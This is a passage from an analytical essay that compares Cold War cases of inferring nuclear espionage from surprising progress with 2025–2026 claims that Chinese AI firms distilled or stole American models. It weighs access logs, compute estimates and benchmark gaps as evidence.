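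The other explanations had problems too. The Soviets might have supplied the uranium before they fell out with China, but the Chinese had publicly complained that Moscow refused them even a sample bomb. A second plant of the same type would have needed about 100 megawatts of electricity, which was hard to reconcile with what the Americans knew of the Chinese power grid. A plant that separated uranium with magnets could have escaped notice, but the method was expensive and inefficient.

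By 24 November, less than six weeks after the test, the Defense Intelligence Agency had correctly identified Lanzhou as the source of the uranium. Burr writes that the plant was producing weapons-grade uranium by late 1963, within months of the photographs that seemed to show it idle. China had not needed a spy or a gift of uranium to surprise the analysts, although the Soviet Union, as an ally, had openly helped with its nuclear programme.

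Hughes noted that if the Soviets had supplied the uranium, China might have enough for only one or two bombs, but if it had an undiscovered plant, it could make many more. An analyst who preferred to credit outsiders therefore risked underestimating China's own capacity to build weapons.

### The W-88 warhead

In 1995 analysts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, studied China's recent nuclear tests and other intelligence. They suspected that China had advanced so quickly by stealing the design of the W-88, a warhead carried on US Navy missiles. The department's intelligence chief, Notra Trulock, assembled a panel of weapons designers and analysts to assess the evidence.

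The panel had direct evidence of a leak, because a Chinese document held by the CIA supported the conclusion that China had obtained classified information about American warheads. The panel had to decide how much the leak explained. *The Predicate*, a chapter of prosecutor Randy Bellows's report to the attorney general, reconstructs what happened next.

The panel finished in September 1995 with nine short conclusions on two pages. Its members agreed that China had obtained classified information through spying. The information had helped the Chinese learn what was achievable and avoid dead ends, much as Fuchs's information had helped Kurchatov. But the panel left open whether spying had caused the Chinese advances, concluding that they "may have occurred indigenously".

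The hardest number to estimate in Bayes' rule is how likely the advance would have been without theft. In the Chinese case, even weapons designers who had built and tested dozens of warheads could not settle it. In August 1995 the FBI heard second-hand that people at the CIA and the Livermore laboratory thought China could reasonably have done the work alone, while people at Los Alamos disagreed. In October the same channel reported a compromise, that success without help was possible but "not probable".

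The FBI never received the panel's nine conclusions. Trulock's office briefed the FBI on 31 October with no weapons designer present and gave a different account of what the panel had found. The wording is blacked out in the public version of Bellows's report. Bellows concluded that, as a result, the FBI investigated "the wrong crime" from May 1996 until early 1999. The FBI concentrated on Los Alamos, although the Navy, contractors and other laboratories had also held the information that China was known to have.

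A later review made the mistake look better supported than it was. In 1997 the CIA wrote its own paper on the Chinese programme and attached a summary of the case from the FBI, which had relied on Trulock's office. Bellows called this "circular reasoning". An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence only if each adds something new, and the FBI's summary repeated an existing claim.

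The main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *China*, prosecutors charged him in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail and then pleaded guilty to one count (Congressional Research Service, 2000).

Official inquiries reached different conclusions because they asked different questions. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads. President Bill Clinton had asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, under former senator Warren Rudman, in March to examine security at the laboratories, and in June the board called the Department of Energy a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". Poor security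 makes theft easier, so Rudman's finding could reasonably raise the starting odds of theft, but it didn't show that China needed stolen secrets to build its warhead.

Cox's finding and the weapons panel's could both be true, since China could have stolen information about the W-88 and still done most of the design work itself. A senator who had led an inquiry into the Lee case argued in the Congressional Record (2001) that nobody would ever know beyond a reasonable doubt whether Lee was a spy, although he thought there was substantial evidence. Even if Lee was a spy, that would not show how much he had helped the Chinese designers.

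### Why 1949 is a misleading success

Decrypted cables and a confession proved that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets. The case is therefore a poor test of whether an early result points to theft, although people remember the early bomb as what exposed the spying. Someone who had argued from the early date alone would have been right about the spying without having strong evidence for it.

The later cases show how differently the three claims can turn out.

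| Surprise | Did spying occur? | Did useful secrets arrive? | Did they cause the surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1953 and 1955 | Yes | Of limited value | Probably not |
| Chinese atomic bomb, 1964 | Not among the explanations Hughes considered | No sign of it | No; analysts had misjudged Lanzhou |
| Chinese warhead, 1990s | Yes, according to the weapons panel | Yes, to some extent | Not established |

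These four cases are not a fair sample, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. But they suggest why the memory of 1949 is so persuasive. Theft can lead to a confession and a trial that make the spy famous. When a country builds an early bomb by itself, intelligence agencies correct their estimate of its factories, and few people outside those agencies will ever read the correction.

Suppose there are 200 rival projects, of which 60 have useful stolen secrets. If half of those 60 finish early, 30 early results involve theft. If a quarter of the other 140 finish early, another 35 early results involve no theft. An investigator who catches the thieves in all 30 cases has 30 memorable stories, even though most of the early results involved no theft.

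One success also provides little reason to trust the inference. In the example, one group of analysts would conclude with 91 percent confidence that an early result means theft, and the other with 46 percent. If theft did occur, the result favours the more confident group by only about two to one. A case without theft favours the less confident group by about six to one, because they gave it a 54 percent chance and the others gave it 9 percent. One clear failure of the inference, such as China's uranium, should therefore outweigh two successes like Joe-1.

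Theories of theft are also hard to disprove. Feoktistov's suggestion about the hydrogen bomb surfaced more than 40 years after the event, and searching the archives cannot rule out a spy who left no record. The analysts got a definite answer about China's uranium from the Lanzhou plant. Without such an answer, suspicion can last indefinitely, and people may come to count an unresolved case as another theft.

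### A mismatch as grounds for an inquiry

Even so, a mismatch is a good reason to start an inquiry. Investigators do not need to believe that theft is probable before they check for it, and a 46 percent chance that a rival has stolen weapons secrets would justify a good deal of work. When Trulock's office proposed its inquiry in 1995, an FBI supervisor wrote on the plan that "at least initially" they needed only "a warm gun barrel", which was a sensible standard for opening a case.

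But the same reasoning would justify an inquiry at a 30 percent chance of theft, before any surprise. An early result makes the inquiry more urgent, and it also raises the chance that the forecast was wrong. In the example with poor inputs, there is a 54 percent chance that no theft occurred, in which case the forecasters need to find their own error. Checking the forecast is also often quicker than investigating a theft. It puts nobody under suspicion either, and the analysts who reconsidered Lanzhou in 1964 did not have to accuse anyone.

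The W-88 case shows how a justified inquiry can go wrong. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of Bellows's report, accepts that Lee warranted investigation and finds no evidence of racial bias in his selection. But Bellows thought the inquiry should have been a "sieve" that identified several suspects, and instead it became a "funnel" from which only Lee and his wife emerged. Lee's name had appeared in the department's records of the case in June 1995, before the inquiry began. The inquiry's final report called him the only person it had found with opportunity, motive and legitimate access.

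Investigators who start from a mismatch have to keep asking whether there was a theft and, if so, what the rival took, because the answer determines who could have been the source. The FBI treated both questions as settled and did not seriously question the basis of its case until December 1998. It learned of the error the following March, partly by chance, when agents visited another laboratory and spoke to a member of the original panel. It began only then to trace everyone who had held the information that China was known to have. Bellows wrote that this work should have started in 1995, when the FBI could still have done it without publicity.

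## Claims of theft based on the cost and computing power of Chinese AI models

People began inferring theft from resources in artificial intelligence in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1. The model rivalled the best American ones and reportedly cost about $5.6 million to train. American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

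### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. The result covered only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. Much of the mismatch arose because people compared this figure with an American company's whole budget.

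Some sceptics thought DeepSeek was hiding chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American rules barred from export to China. He produced no records to support this.

Others alleged theft. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators he did not believe that DeepSeek had done everything above board. He spoke of stolen intellectual property, break-ins and Nvidia chips that had got around export controls, but did not present evidence for each of these separate accusations. The same week, OpenAI made a narrower claim, telling the *Financial Times* it had seen some evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This claim concerned OpenAI's own service, so it did not depend on what DeepSeek had spent.

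Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in his essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that V3's cost was roughly normal. He estimated that the cost of a given ability usually falls about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was weaker than the American models of a year earlier, by a margin equivalent to a factor of about two in cost. A cost eight times lower would therefore have been on trend. Eight times V3's 5.6 million dollars is about 45 million, which fits his statement that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions.

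Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had a reason to deny that DeepSeek had made them pointless. But his calculation accounted for most of the mismatch without assuming theft. It did not rule out copying by DeepSeek, and he explicitly took no position on distillation.

### What the American companies recorded

Much better evidence appeared in 2026, when American developers published findings from their own access records. Toner's Senate testimony (2026) cited disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

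SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington think tank in October, breaks down Anthropic's figures by company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

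DeepSeek, whose low costs had aroused the most suspicion, accounted for less than 1 percent of the February total. That count is a minimum and covers only one American provider, so DeepSeek may have taken far more elsewhere. Still, the size of the gap between a company's resources and its results was a poor guide to how much Anthropic caught it taking.

Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. In September it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

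These records are direct evidence, but SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Requests are hard to attribute because customers reach the American models through relays called "transfer stations", which hide their origin. Not every exchange produces training data. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. A company that does this may only be reselling the answers.

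Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a report carried by NDTV. A November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and using these to further train an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review, carried by Military Times as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), found the practice in more than 80 papers and patents from military and security-linked institutions. One military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries.

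Papers like these leave little doubt that distillation happened, and finding them didn't require an estimate of computing power. But distillation is common and often lawful. Most of the projects produced small, specialised models, so the papers are little help in judging how much DeepSeek or Moonshot depended on distillation for a flagship model.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The American government made its most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, through millions of requests to American models. They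 thought the Chinese government probably knew.

According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and spread requests over many routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs for providers to look for, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. An investigator can find these signs without knowing how many chips the customer owns.

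The agencies went further and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it does not show how much the data improved their models. The data was a small share of what a large model is trained on. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 1 percent of the total. However, a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training, when developers refine a model that already has its basic abilities.

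The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of 5.6 million dollars "misleading" because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The agencies are unlikely to have meant the purchase price, since ten billion tokens at an illustrative ten dollars per million would cost 100,000 dollars, less than 2 percent of the reported figure. The objection makes more sense if the true cost includes what American companies spent building the models that generated the data. In that case, the complaint is that DeepSeek benefited from their research, which would not make its account of its own training run false.

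The DeepSeek passage also has inconsistent dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the stated period ended. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have been describing later versions. Even so, most of the listed models came out too late to explain the performance that surprised people in January 2025.

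The agencies make a more specific charge against Moonshot, that it took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which had startled American observers in July 2026. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot had released K3 by 17 July. Less than six weeks is too short for the main training of a large model, so Fable 5 data could have helped only with the final refinement.

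The companies that distil "see significantly shorter AI development timelines", according to the advisory's summary, which gives no figure for the time saved.

### Denials and the case for efficiency

China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" the next day and said Washington was using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, NDTV reported.

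Moonshot had already denied that distillation produced Kimi K3 and attributed the gains to changes in the model's architecture. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the agencies' claims were "still contested allegations".

Several analysts think the Chinese companies really are more efficient. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said a shortage of compute had driven Chinese developers to find more efficient ways to calculate attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. He said their algorithms cut the complexity of those calculations by an order of magnitude. This is a plausible way to get more from fewer chips, although it does not make the whole of training ten times cheaper.

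Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from leading models give a new model a useful start in reasoning but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert is less certain, writing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the impact of the operations Anthropic described was very mixed and that outsiders cannot easily tell how much other use went undetected.

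Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, weighs the explanations most carefully in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how a developer could overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. New algorithms are unlikely to be enough, because richer companies also have talented researchers and can run more experiments. Imitating published or rumoured methods helps both richer and poorer companies, but distillation more clearly favours the poorer ones.

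Epoch AI cites an experiment in which DeepSeek trained smaller Alibaba models on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. A version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 percent. A version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent on a harder mathematics test, where R1 scored 79.8 percent. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's ability, but far less to a very small model. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and warns that models trained this way may do better on particular tests than in general use.

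Epoch AI also estimates that about four billion tokens were enough for this experiment, and that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion from its roughly 13 million exchanges with Claude. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded a little over one billion. That would be a useful addition to the training data for R1 or a later model, but it is much weaker evidence that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work.

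### The compute gap and the performance gap

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put American compute at roughly 16 times China's. Other published figures measure different things. Osmonbekov cites a White House report putting the US share of the world's compute at 74 percent. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

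A count of the chips inside China can also understate what a Chinese company can use, because the company can rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to return with a trained model.

Analysts usually express the performance gap as a length of time. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most estimates measure how long ago an American model reached the score a Chinese model has now. Companies release models weeks or months apart and rarely match one another's scores exactly, so the estimate depends on how the analyst treats the intervals between releases.

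Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* includes two of the recent estimates in the table. Some of the table's estimates cover all open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Estimate | Date | Gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Best open-weight and closed models on an index of many tests |
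| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Chinese open-weight and leading closed models on cyber tasks |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months | Best Chinese and American models across dozens of tests |

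The gap between Chinese and American models can look smaller or larger depending on the scores used. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models were within 6 percent of American ones on leading tests in June 2026. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated Kimi K3 as a sign that the lead had gone, and mentioned distillation and smuggled chips as reasons. By September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one ranking as American companies released new models. The mismatch between Chinese models' performance and the resources used to build them would therefore have looked larger in July than in September.

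### The missing six and a half months

80,000 Hours makes the clearest argument from a mismatch between China's computing power and its models. Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but its models are only six and a half months behind. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

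These figures fit a simple formula. Let *C* be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let *g* be the number of times by which the compute needed to match an existing model falls each year. A developer with less compute can match an older model once the requirement has fallen far enough, so the expected lag is

lag in months = 12 × log *C* / log *g*

If the ratio is 16 and the lag is 13 months, the requirement falls about 13-fold a year. Four times as many chips would reduce the ratio to 4 and the lag to six and a half months.

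The rate of decline is highly uncertain. In 2025, Amodei used a rate of four times a year for cost. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a much faster rate, and the discussion includes estimates of 3 and 16 to 26 times a year. The table shows how much the expected lag changes with the rate, with a second column for a compute ratio half as large.

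| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Expected lag at 16 to 1 | Expected lag at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30 months | 23 months |
| 13 times | 13 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 8 months | 6 months |

If the compute requirement falls 60-fold a year and rented chips bring the true ratio down to 8 to 1, an analyst should expect a lag of about six months, so there is no mismatch. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, the mismatch is far larger than 80,000 Hours supposes. The formula is crude, since countries do not put all their compute into one model, but better modelling would still need values for both uncertain numbers. As with the probability formula, the strength of the conclusion depends on how well the analyst knows the inputs.

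A fast rate would not clear the Chinese companies of copying. Developers often train cheap models on the answers of expensive ones, so distillation may partly explain why the requirement falls so quickly. A model that is on trend can therefore still get much of its ability from another company's model.

The records of millions of exchanges support the claim that distillation contributed, but not that it accounts for the entire six and a half months, because that remainder would also include the effect of anything else that helped Chinese developers. SCSP writes more generally that "convergence does not establish causation." Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, itself lists talent and loopholes in export controls alongside distillation.

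### What happened when access tightened

The effects of blocking distillation are better evidence of how much it contributes. OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking it more aggressively in September 2026. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

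The reports also discussed rented chips, but mostly because losing access to them could delay future models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when data centres abroad provide Chinese companies with advanced computing above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and one source thought Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027.

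Existing operators had 90 days to obtain licences, so in November the rule had barely begun to affect them. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), published on 3 December, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected blocks on distillation to slow the refinement of existing models first, and limits on remote computing to hinder the large training runs that produce new ones.

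The delays are evidence that Chinese developers relied on both answers from American models and American chips, but the two effects are hard to separate because both restrictions tightened within three months. The sources were anonymous, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame Washington. GLM-5.5 was also designed with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, and such a large increase could have caused delays anyway. Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, so the supply of answers had not stopped.

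*미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, cites a source inside DeepSeek who estimated that completely blocking distillation would widen the company's gap with the best American model from between three and six months to nine months. If so, distillation shortens the gap by roughly three to six months. 80,000 Hours expected a 13-month gap from compute alone, about four months longer than the estimated gap without distillation. Efficiency, talent or errors in the forecast would have to explain that difference.

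### Stolen methods and stolen weights

Distillation requires only a model's answers. Stealing methods means taking the knowledge of how to build or train a model, such as source code or chip designs, while stealing weights means taking the finished model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also treats distillation separately from industrial espionage and access to chips.

The main accusations from 2025 and 2026 divide as follows.

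| Claim | What the developer allegedly took or hid | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, January 2025 | Restricted chips | His own understanding, without public records |
| Lutnick, January 2025 | Intellectual property and chips | General accusation, without separate evidence for each |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Answers | Direct evidence from access records |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Answers | Alleged campaigns; importance inferred from their scale |
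| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Answers | Direct evidence that it happened; mismatch for how much it helped |

In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The charge concerned his alleged conduct, not a Chinese model that seemed too good for its budget. Companies can also imitate a method without stealing it. After OpenAI introduced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

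Nobody is publicly known to have proved the theft of a model's weights solely from a mismatch between a developer's resources and its model's performance. The best-known loss of weights, the leak of Meta's Llama in March 2023, became public because people posted the files online. The performance gap is also weak evidence of theft, because a company with a copy of the latest Claude could run it immediately and would not need to trail it by half a year. A thief might instead use the copy only to train other models, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from distillation. To prove that someone had taken the weights, an investigator would need a record of the files leaving the company or a copy of them in someone else's possession.

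## What the atomic case does and does not show about AI

The argument that a company must have copied its AI model because it had too few chips has the same four steps as the 1949 argument that the Soviets must have stolen the bomb, but the evidence at each step is different. Theft could help an AI developer far more than Fuchs helped Kurchatov, so a very large mismatch between a developer's resources and its model's abilities could be stronger evidence of theft than Joe-1 was. A small mismatch is weaker evidence, because outsiders can badly misjudge a developer's compute and the meaning of its scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do).

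### The two cases part by part

| Part of the argument | Soviet bomb | AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium, estimated from known deposits | Compute, estimated from chip sales, customs records and reports of smuggling | A developer can rent compute in another country |
| Industrial plant | Reactors and chemical works in closed cities | Data centres | Outsiders can often estimate a data centre's capacity, but not whose model it is training |
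| Skilled people | Physicists whose prewar papers were in American libraries | Researchers who publish some methods and change employers | Knowledge spreads lawfully much faster |
| Prediction rule | American interval from first reactor to first test | Trend in performance for a given amount of compute | The AI trend rests on many models, but it can change within months |
| Observed result | Radioactive debris | Benchmark scores | Debris proved that a bomb had exploded, while scores are a matter of degree |
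| Direct evidence of theft | Venona cables, which exposed Fuchs about five years after he reported | Access logs | A company can read its logs at once, but a thief can hide behind false accounts |

Data centres are easier to assess than the Soviet plutonium works were. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. In the summer of 1949, American analysts did not know that the Soviets had built a graphite reactor.

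Outsiders used to learn a good deal from what researchers published and from noticing when they stopped. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how the Soviets realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. A lack of publications is less informative in AI, where all the leading American developers have stopped publishing their advances, according to Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies. That also makes it harder to judge how efficiently any of them uses its chips.

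### What a thief would gain

The Soviets took almost four years to test a copy of the American bomb after receiving a detailed plan of it. In Ord's diagram of the requirements for a bomb, a builder has to complete every box in a column. A stolen design fills only one box, because it supplies no uranium or plutonium.

Stealing a model's weights would spare the thief most of the work of developing it, because the victim has already gathered the data, paid for the chips and done the training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes copying the files as trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, although they can run to terabytes. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer. *Situational Awareness* compares such a theft to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Unlike a bomb, which can be used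 only once, a stolen model can be run in as many copies as the thief's chips allow.

By most estimates, spies saved the Soviets two years or less. A developer with stolen weights could match its victim as soon as it had the model running, so theft could advance an AI developer further and faster than it advanced the Soviet bomb program.

The advantage from stealing a model's weights might not last, because a thief who does not know how the victim trained the model cannot easily build a successor, and the victim may release one within months. Situational Awareness argued that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would do little for China without the method used to train it. It predicted that stolen weights would matter much more once models could do AI research themselves.

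Stolen methods are closer to what Fuchs passed on, because the thief still has to do the training. Situational Awareness estimated that stolen methods could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. This forecast assumes that progress depends heavily on ideas that a spy could pass on. If progress comes mainly from using more chips, stolen methods would help less. Some expertise, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiment to try next, is also hard to steal because nobody has written it down.

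### Less certain inputs and results

The American error about known Soviet uranium reserves in 1947 was small compared with today's uncertainty about Chinese compute. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own factories, for a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million.

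Compute rented abroad could widen this range greatly. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. These are rough outer limits, and the true figure may be far below the upper one. Adding them to the chips inside China gives a total of 2 to 12 million. Estimating the compute behind a single model is harder still, because the analyst also has to guess how the company divided its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

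The Soviet project shows that the effect of a hidden resource can be mistaken for the effect of espionage. Ord cites Kurchatov's judgement that captured German uranium brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, which matches some estimates of the time saved by espionage. An analyst who did not know about the uranium could easily have attributed that year to stolen secrets. Smuggled or rented chips can lead to the same mistake about AI progress.

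Efficiency can also change suddenly. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Ord writes that small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and that the machines were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Anyone who used the size of America's wartime plants to assess a later enrichment programme would have badly misjudged it.

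Situational Awareness estimates that AI methods usually gain about half an order of magnitude in efficiency a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate, a developer whose methods are seven months ahead of what analysts assume gets about twice as much from each chip as they expect.

A model's benchmark score may also be unreliable. If the developer prepared the model for a well-known benchmark, the score will overstate its general ability, and analysts who trust it may try to explain a mismatch between resources and ability that does not exist. But analysts can test a public model repeatedly, whereas the explosion of Joe-1 destroyed the details of its design. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a company that suspects theft can compare them directly with its own.

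### What writers on AI have taken from the bomb

Ord uses the atomic spies to argue that even an AI developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The developer would therefore have almost no lead in which to make a powerful system safe, so Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work.

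The atomic case supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The implosion design leaked within months, but the American lead lasted four years because the Soviets had to build an industry. Ord's conclusion is more convincing for AI, particularly if the weights leak as well as the ideas. He acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including a large spy network and many sympathisers abroad, but guesses that spying will remain highly effective.

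Learning early which route to take may have helped the Soviets more than the technical details did. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought spying saved them two years, mainly because they learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. In AI, the nearest equivalent is learning which line of research has worked for a competitor. A developer can often find that out lawfully, from a product announcement or a new employee.

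Gordin compares the American forecasts with attempts to predict artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thinks the Americans had the easier task, because they were watching one rival build a device they already understood. AI forecasters have to follow many organisations with private information, and the forecasters don't agree on what they are predicting. Accusations of theft can be vague in the same way. "As good as the best American model" could refer to one mathematics test, an average of many tests or usefulness to customers, and the size of the mismatch between resources and results depends on which one the accuser means.

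Many writers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI at all. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and collects the main objections:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has a single purpose.
- Software is hard to detect.
- Private companies do much of the research.
- People disagree about how dangerous AI is.
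- The technology changes fast and unpredictably.

Most of these objections target proposals for treaties and inspectors, but some also weaken the inference from resources to theft. The inference is a good deal weaker when a resource has many uses. No ordinary industry needed as much pure calcium as the Soviets ordered from Bitterfeld, so the order pointed to a uranium programme. A large order of AI chips, however, might be for recommending videos. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is has no bearing on whether a company stole its model.

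Hatz also reports two limits Sastry and colleagues found in the comparison between uranium and compute. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Because of the second limit, a small company can have an innocent explanation for results that its own compute could never have produced. It can download a strong model and train it a little further. No similar explanation was available for Joe-1, because the Smyth Report gave Soviet engineers a great deal of knowledge but no plutonium.

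Hatz defends the comparison because differences can be instructive, and a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is a useful warning. She accepts that a single case is a weak basis for general rules. Ord likewise compares the history of the atomic bomb to a traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land" rather than a map. The history of Joe-1 can show how an inference goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how likely it is that a particular AI developer has stolen technology.

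### A model that looks four times too good

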